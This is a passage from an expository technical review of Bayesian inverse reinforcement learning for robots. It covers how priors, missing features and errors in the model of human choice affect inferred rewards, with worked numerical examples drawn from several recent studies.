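likelihood of an action in a state under reward R = sum of (similarity of the earlier action and state × similarity of the earlier reward to R) ÷ sum of (similarity of the earlier reward to R)

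Both sums run over all earlier observations. The prior over R stays separate, and Mandyam and colleagues use a uniform or normal distribution for it.

In the search game, the known rewards could be the health weights that participants state on a slider. Suppose that at doors with a threat probability of 0.7, people with stated weights near 0.8 used protection 80% of the time and people with weights near 0.3 used it 10% of the time. The robot would then estimate that a new person is eight times as likely to use protection if their weight is 0.8 as if it is 0.3. The choice rule with a coefficient of 1 gives a ratio of 132. If the prior favours 0.3 by seven to one and the person uses protection, the probability that their weight is 0.8 becomes 0.53 with the estimated likelihood and 0.95 with the choice rule. If the invented percentages were real, the choice rule would make the robot far too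 confident.

Mandyam and colleagues tested KD-BIRL in small grid worlds and in a simulator of sepsis treatment, where it had demonstrations from four tasks with known rewards. They compared it with AVRIL, a fast approximate form of Bayesian IRL, run with and without an informed prior based on the same four tasks. With fewer than 1,000 observations of the new task, the rewards KD-BIRL inferred led to treatment at least as good as that from either version of AVRIL. Its results also varied much less than those of AVRIL with the informed prior.

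This doesn't show that earlier data are generally more useful in the likelihood than in the prior. Mandyam and colleagues' informed prior reduces all the earlier rewards to one mean and one variance, and they say the variance was large. A hierarchical or mixture prior would have been a stronger competitor. They also warn that informed priors in general can introduce bias or make the inference less sensitive to new demonstrations. But a likelihood estimated from unrepresentative people can also introduce bias, and it affects every new observation, whereas a prior enters only once.

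Mandyam and colleagues prove that the posterior converges on the rewards that explain the new demonstrations if both data sets grow without limit and the earlier rewards cover the range of possible ones. The proof doesn't establish how fast this happens. The method is also less accurate when there are many rewards to learn. In a grid with 25 separate rewards, it found the goal but got the rewards of some other cells wrong, so the researchers used weighted features instead for larger problems.

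## Priors that are wrong, and priors that leave out the person's real objective

The prior in the one-building example is mistaken, but the robot can recover from it because it gives the careful person's weight a probability of 0.1. If the prior is the mixture of two types, a weight of 0.5 has zero probability, so the robot can never learn it.

### A probability of zero

If the prior excludes a weight, Bayes' rule keeps it excluded:

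prior probability of w = 0

posterior probability of w = (likelihood of the choice under w × 0) ÷ probability of the choice = 0

If the prior gives the person's real objective a probability of zero, that probability stays at zero however long the robot watches. The prior term in the log-odds sum is then minus infinity, and no number of observations can cancel it.

A robot whose prior excludes the person's true weight can still become confident in a wrong one, because the posterior must sum to one. Suppose a designer allows only health weights of 0.3 and 0.5, with equal probability, and the robot meets someone with a weight of 0.8. The person chooses alone at three doors with a threat probability of 0.7 and uses protection each time. Each choice is about 25 times as likely under 0.5 as under 0.3, so after three choices the robot favours 0.5 by about 15,000 to one. It still recommends walking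 in, because 0.5 is below the threshold of 0.59.

The data gave reason to doubt the candidate weights, since someone with a weight of 0.5 would use protection at all three doors only about six times in a thousand. But Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the data, so the posterior shows only how the candidates compare with each other, even if they all fit the data badly.

The problem is easy to avoid when only one weight is unknown. If the designer gives a weight of 0.8 a prior probability of 0.01, three unaided choices are enough to make it more probable than 0.5. In statistics, Cromwell's rule is the advice to give everything possible some probability.

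It is much harder for designers to avoid giving zero prior probability to possibilities they haven't thought of. If a robot's reward function contains only health and time, its prior is in effect certain that every other feature has zero weight. When someone avoids a building because they know the people inside, the robot will infer that they place unusual weights on health and time.

### A starting reward that comparisons can correct

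A wrong starting point does much less harm if the learner can move away from it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with a reward function that someone has already written or learned, and add a correction to it:

reward = starting reward + learned correction

The starting reward stays fixed, and a neural network learns a correction to it from comparisons. In each comparison, a person or a program picks the better of two short clips of the robot's behaviour. The likelihood of each answer follows the noisily rational choice rule.

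Cao and colleagues tested three kinds of starting reward. The first was a simple hand-written proxy, such as the distance from the robot's hand to the object plus the distance from the object to its goal. The second was a reward function that GPT-5, a language model, wrote from the simulator's source code and a description of the task. The third came from inverse reinforcement learning on 50 demonstrations. A simulated teacher made the comparisons according to the task's true reward. The baseline was PEBBLE, a method that learns from comparisons without a starting reward.

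In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button or opening a door, all three starting rewards beat PEBBLE. The one GPT-5 wrote gave the highest success rate and the fastest learning. In DM-Control, where a two-legged and a four-legged robot had to walk, GPT-5's reward led to slower learning than a proxy based only on whether the torso was upright.

For the two-legged walker, GPT-5 correctly identified speed, posture and height as the things that matter, but wrongly added them together. The task's true reward multiplies posture by a term that grows with speed. The table compares the rewards, calculated from the published formulas, for a walker with an upright torso. In the "first step", the walker moves at a quarter of the target speed of one metre per second, with its torso 20 centimetres too low.

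| Behaviour | True reward, share of maximum | GPT-5's reward, share of maximum | Upright proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.17 | 0.50 | Maximum |
| First step | 0.31 | 0.41 | Maximum |
| Walking at 1 m/s | 1.00 | 1.00 | Maximum |
| Walking at 1.5 m/s | 1.00 | 0.57 | Maximum |

Cao and colleagues say the problem is that GPT-5's reward function rewards standing still, which the correction has to cancel before it can do anything useful. That can't be the whole explanation, because the proxy also gives a motionless walker the maximum score. The second row suggests the rest. A clumsy first step nearly doubles the true reward and doesn't change the proxy reward, but it lowers GPT-5's. The comparisons have less to correct when the starting reward ignores walking than when it discourages the first attempts.

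The correction can overcome a badly wrong proxy, though. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the proxy reward in the button-pressing task, the robot still reached a success rate of 100%, and within 50,000 training steps its reward function agreed with nearly all of the teacher's preferences. In a door-unlocking task, the robot also recovered from the reversed proxy, but it learned more slowly than PEBBLE did with no starting reward.

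A good starting reward helped most when the comparisons were unreliable. With 10% of the teacher's answers reversed in the button task, the success rate was 98.8% with the starting reward and 16.0% for the baseline without one. With 15% reversed, the rates were 46.0% and 2.3%. Similarly, in the building example, a lower rationality coefficient gives the prior more influence. But a starting reward wasn't enough by itself, since robots trained on one without any comparisons succeeded at most 60% of the time.

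### How far the comparison with a prior holds

The method isn't Bayesian, although Cao and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule. They begin with a normal prior centred on the starting reward r₀ and look for the most probable reward function:

best r = the r that maximises log-likelihood of the comparisons − (r − r₀)² ÷ 2σ²

The second term is a squared penalty of the kind Choi and Kim showed to be equivalent to a normal prior. But like MandRIL, the method produces a single reward function without a posterior. The robot couldn't, for example, use the information-gain method to choose its next question without a separate estimate of its uncertainty.

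In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard limit that keeps the correction between −1 and 1 at every step. The penalty implies a normal prior, which gives every reward function some probability, while the limit gives none to any reward more than 1 away from the starting value. To keep the limit from excluding the right reward, they scale down any starting reward that varies too much for the correction to overcome. In their tests the limit seems to have been wide enough.

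When the proxy reward is reversed, the correction network can learn that low values are good and apply that rule everywhere, because it takes the proxy's value as an input. An ordinary normal prior centred on the reversed proxy has no way to do this. Once the network has learned the rule, a reversed proxy is almost as useful to it as a correct one.

### Asking a language model for the prior

A language model can also set a real Bayesian prior. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) ask a language model how a new user would trade off the features of a choice, in units the model can reason about, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. They convert the answers into weights and centre a normal prior with a fixed spread on them. Bayes' rule then updates the prior after each choice, as in the rest of this literature.

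The method was tested on seven sets of recorded choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 test users in each. No robots were involved, but the choice rule and the weighted sum of features are the same as in the robot studies. The table shows how often each prior correctly predicted a user's choice with no data on that user's other choices. The last column gives results for a hierarchical model fitted to between 284 and 1,204 other users.

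| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language-model prior | Prior from other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Petrol or electric car | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

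The language model's prior was significantly more accurate than the uninformed one on all seven. The two largest gains, of 37 and 40 percentage points, make it look a little better than it is, because the uninformed prior did worse than guessing on the travel data. Arcanjo and colleagues explain that averaging over weights centred on zero favours options with extreme features. This is another prior that is neutral about the weights but still favours some recommendations over others.

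For the Chinese car buyers, the language model's prior picked the right car more often than the uninformed prior, but it was too confident when it was wrong, which accuracy doesn't measure. It therefore did worse on log-loss, a score that penalises a prediction for giving too little probability to what the person actually chose.

Arcanjo and colleagues also measured how many people a researcher would have to survey to get a prior as good as the language model's. The number was between about 6 and 40 when they judged the priors by log-loss, and about 6 at most when they judged them by accuracy, except for beer, where it was about 65. A designer with data like Bhat and Shi's, from 45 earlier participants in the same game, would probably do better to use that data. The language model is most useful for the first few users of something new.

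Most of the model's information was about the task, not the person. On four of the seven data sets, accuracy was slightly higher with no information about the user than with details such as age and income. The advantage over the uninformed prior also faded quickly. On three data sets, the difference in accuracy disappeared after one observed choice.

The researchers set the spread of the prior themselves because the language model was bad at judging its own uncertainty. They had to widen its stated ranges about 16-fold before the robot learned as fast with them as with the fixed spread. An error this large can make a wrong prior act almost like one that rules out the person's real weight. With a normal prior, a weight one standard deviation from the centre is 1.6 times less probable than the centre. If the designer makes the prior 16 times narrower, the same weight is 16 standard deviations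 out and about 10⁵⁶ times less probable than the centre. That probability isn't zero, but it may as well be for a robot that sees only a few dozen choices. Overconfident demonstrations could likewise leave a person's real weight with almost no probability.

The person could set the centre of the prior instead. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a program shows the person plain statements of what it would infer from each choice, and the person confirms or edits them. The answers become the centre of a normal prior over the weights. People can therefore object to a wrong inference immediately, whereas ordinary Bayesian IRL needs more choices to contradict it.

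Neither method assigns any probability to features missing from the preference model. For example, the language model in *Agentic-Priors* could contain the information that some travellers get sick on trains, but the method doesn't prompt it for that.

### A push for a reason the robot doesn't know

Physical corrections make the problem of missing features easy to see. A robot arm is carrying a cup, and a person pushes it down to keep the cup close to the table, but the robot's reward function has no feature for height above the table. A standard learner treats the push as evidence about the features it does have, so it changes their weights instead. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extend their 2018 method for detecting when this happens.

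Their robot doesn't fix the rationality coefficient β in advance. It keeps a joint distribution over the weights and β, and updates both:

posterior of (weights, β) ∝ likelihood of the motion under (weights, β) × prior of (weights, β)

If some set of weights explains the person's motion well, the probability moves to those weights and to high values of β. If none does, the motion is best explained by assuming that the person hardly follows the robot's cost function, so the probability moves to low values of β whatever the weights. At β = 0, the posterior over the weights equals the prior, as in the building example, and the robot ignores the input. Bobu and colleagues also fix the overall size of the weights, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf did, so that larger weights can't make up for a low β.

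Pushes need extra modeling because the robot has to respond while the arm is moving. The model assumes that people also dislike effort, so they should push no harder than necessary to get the change they want. A hard push that barely improves any known feature therefore looks irrational. The robot first estimates β from how the push changes the features, then uses that estimate to update the weights.

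A robot that finds only low values of β plausible could stop and ask the person what they meant, or discard the push and continue. The right choice depends on the setting, but asking seems better when the person has a hand on the robot's arm.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate the inference using demonstrations to a robot whose features are efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a computer-generated demonstration kept the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right weights with the highest available β. A person's demonstration of the same behavior led to the right weights with a lower β and less certainty. When the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a distance that wasn't among the robot's features, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. The researchers also had people correct a real seven-jointed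 arm. They describe their results as promising, though all their experiments involved planning movements with only a few features.

### What caution costs

Suppose the robot can carry the cup along three paths and knows only two features, time and closeness to the laptop. The direct path has penalties of 2 for time and 7 for closeness, a detour around the laptop has 8 and 2, and a low path near the table has 12 and 5. The low path is worse than the detour on both features, so no weights can make it the best. The laptop weight is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, and the time weight is 1 minus the laptop weight. At the mean laptop weight of 0.5, the robot takes the direct path.

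The ordinary learner assumes β = 1, while the cautious learner gives equal probability to β = 1 and β = 0. The table shows what each infers from one push, which both treat as a choice among the three paths.

| Push | Learner | Probability of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Mean laptop weight | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down to the low path | Ordinary | 0.003, 0.210, 0.787 | 0.81 | Detour |
| Down to the low path | Cautious | 0.316, 0.327, 0.356 | 0.52 | Direct |
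| Sideways to the detour | Ordinary | 0.006, 0.283, 0.711 | 0.78 | Detour |
| Sideways to the detour | Cautious | 0.147, 0.305, 0.548 | 0.66 | Detour |

After the downward push, the ordinary learner infers that the person is worried about the laptop, and takes a detour the person didn't ask for. It is even more confident about this than after the sideways push, which was about the laptop. A weight of 0.9 gives the downward push a probability of only 4%, but that is nearly four times the probability given by the next best candidate. The cautious learner hardly changes its beliefs, and puts a probability of 0.95 on β = 0.

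After the sideways push, the cautious learner's probability of 0.9 rises to only 0.55, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary learner, and the cautious learner needs a second push to exceed 0.71. Bobu and colleagues write that their framework doesn't impede a robot whose features are adequate. In this example, the framework slows the robot down but doesn't stop it from finding the right weights.

The designer can reduce this drawback only by accepting more of the original problem. If the cautious learner starts with a probability of 0.1 on β = 0 instead of 0.5, the sideways push raises the probability of a 0.9 weight to 0.68, almost as much as for the ordinary learner. But the downward push then raises the mean laptop weight to 0.60, which is enough to send the robot on the detour. The robot also needs a prior for how often people push for reasons its model leaves out.

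A low β is also ambiguous, because it can mean a missing feature or a clumsy person. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may fit a push fairly well with the wrong features and treat the remaining error as noise. This happens more often as the list of features gets longer. If the low path had also been the best way past the laptop, neither learner in the example would have detected a problem. Only a variety of pushes in different situations would show that no single set of weights explains them all.

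### Errors in the model of behaviour

A robot can have the right features and a good prior and still infer the wrong reward because its model of how people choose is wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a small error in that model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all plans the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs are close to 0.5 because most reward functions are largely unrelated.

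Their answer is mostly no. One theorem covers any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the noisily rational model. If the set of possible rewards is broad enough, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can lead to an almost completely wrong ranking. In the simplest case, a person who barely cares about the outcome behaves almost randomly, and so does someone with exactly the opposite preferences, so a tiny error can confuse the two. Requiring every reward function to have the same overall size doesn't help, because a reward can contain large numbers that cancel out and still leave the person almost indifferent.

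Two more theorems concern what the robot assumes about the person's situation. One such assumption is the discount rate, which sets how much a later reward counts. Suppose a person can go to a destination directly or through a halfway point, and the robot assumes that a reward one step later counts for 0.90 as much. Now add 900 to the reward for reaching the halfway point, and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the step after it. The two changes cancel at 0.90, so the robot can't tell this reward function from the original. But if the person discounts at 0.89, the changes make the longer route worth 10 more. With larger numbers, they can outweigh everything else in the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the error in the discount rate is.

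The same is true of errors about how actions lead to outcomes. In one of their examples, an agent on a slippery floor sometimes slides diagonally. Two reward functions are equivalent there, since both favour moving right on average. On a floor with good grip, one of them rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left. A robot that watches someone on the slippery floor and then plans for the floor with good grip could do the opposite of what that person wants.

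These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to prove them. The rewards in the discounting example, 900 followed by a penalty of 1,000, would be strange for anyone to have, and a prior can rule them out. If the designer has good reason to believe that no single reward is larger than about 10, the same error in the discount rate can shift the comparison in this example by only about 0.1.

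Skalse and Abate make this argument more generally in their appendix. A designer may know that the reward depends only on certain features, or only on the final outcome, and can restrict the set of possible rewards accordingly. The theorems that rule out a guarantee for all rewards may then no longer apply. A Bayesian prior can restrict the rewards less rigidly. Suppose a set of reward functions has a total prior probability of at least 95%, and the learner always picks a reward from this set if any of them fits the behaviour. If the model of behaviour is accurate enough for every reward in the set, the inferred reward will be close to the real one with a probability of at least 95%.

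That guarantee applies only if the 95% figure holds for the people the robot will meet and the model of behaviour is accurate enough within the set. The designer has to check both conditions. A smaller set makes the second easier to satisfy and the first harder. Michigan's set is very small because it uses a single number to weigh health against time. This leaves little room for unusual errors, but it can't represent a participant who also cares about something else.

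### Which errors a better prior can fix

A better prior over the reward weights gives the robot a better starting estimate, before it has observed any of the person's choices. Widening the prior fixes overconfidence. A good prior can also decide between weights that explain the person's behaviour equally well, though the decision is right only as often as the prior's assumptions about people are.

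A prior on reward weights can limit the damage from a wrong model of behaviour, as in the discounting example, but it doesn't correct the model. The designer could also put a prior on the model's parameters, as Bobu and colleagues do for β. This has limits, because the robot then has to learn both the person's values and their mistakes from the same choices. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate the two.

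Shifting probability among the existing candidates can't add a missing feature. If the robot with the cup had known the person's laptop weight exactly, the downward push wouldn't have misled it, but it would still have carried the cup too high. The designer has to add height as a feature, and then even a poor prior is good enough. Suppose the cup's height has a cost of 2 on the low path and 10 on the other two, and the designer adds a candidate who cares only about height, with a prior probability of 0.05. For the ordinary learner, a single downward push raises that probability to 0.75.
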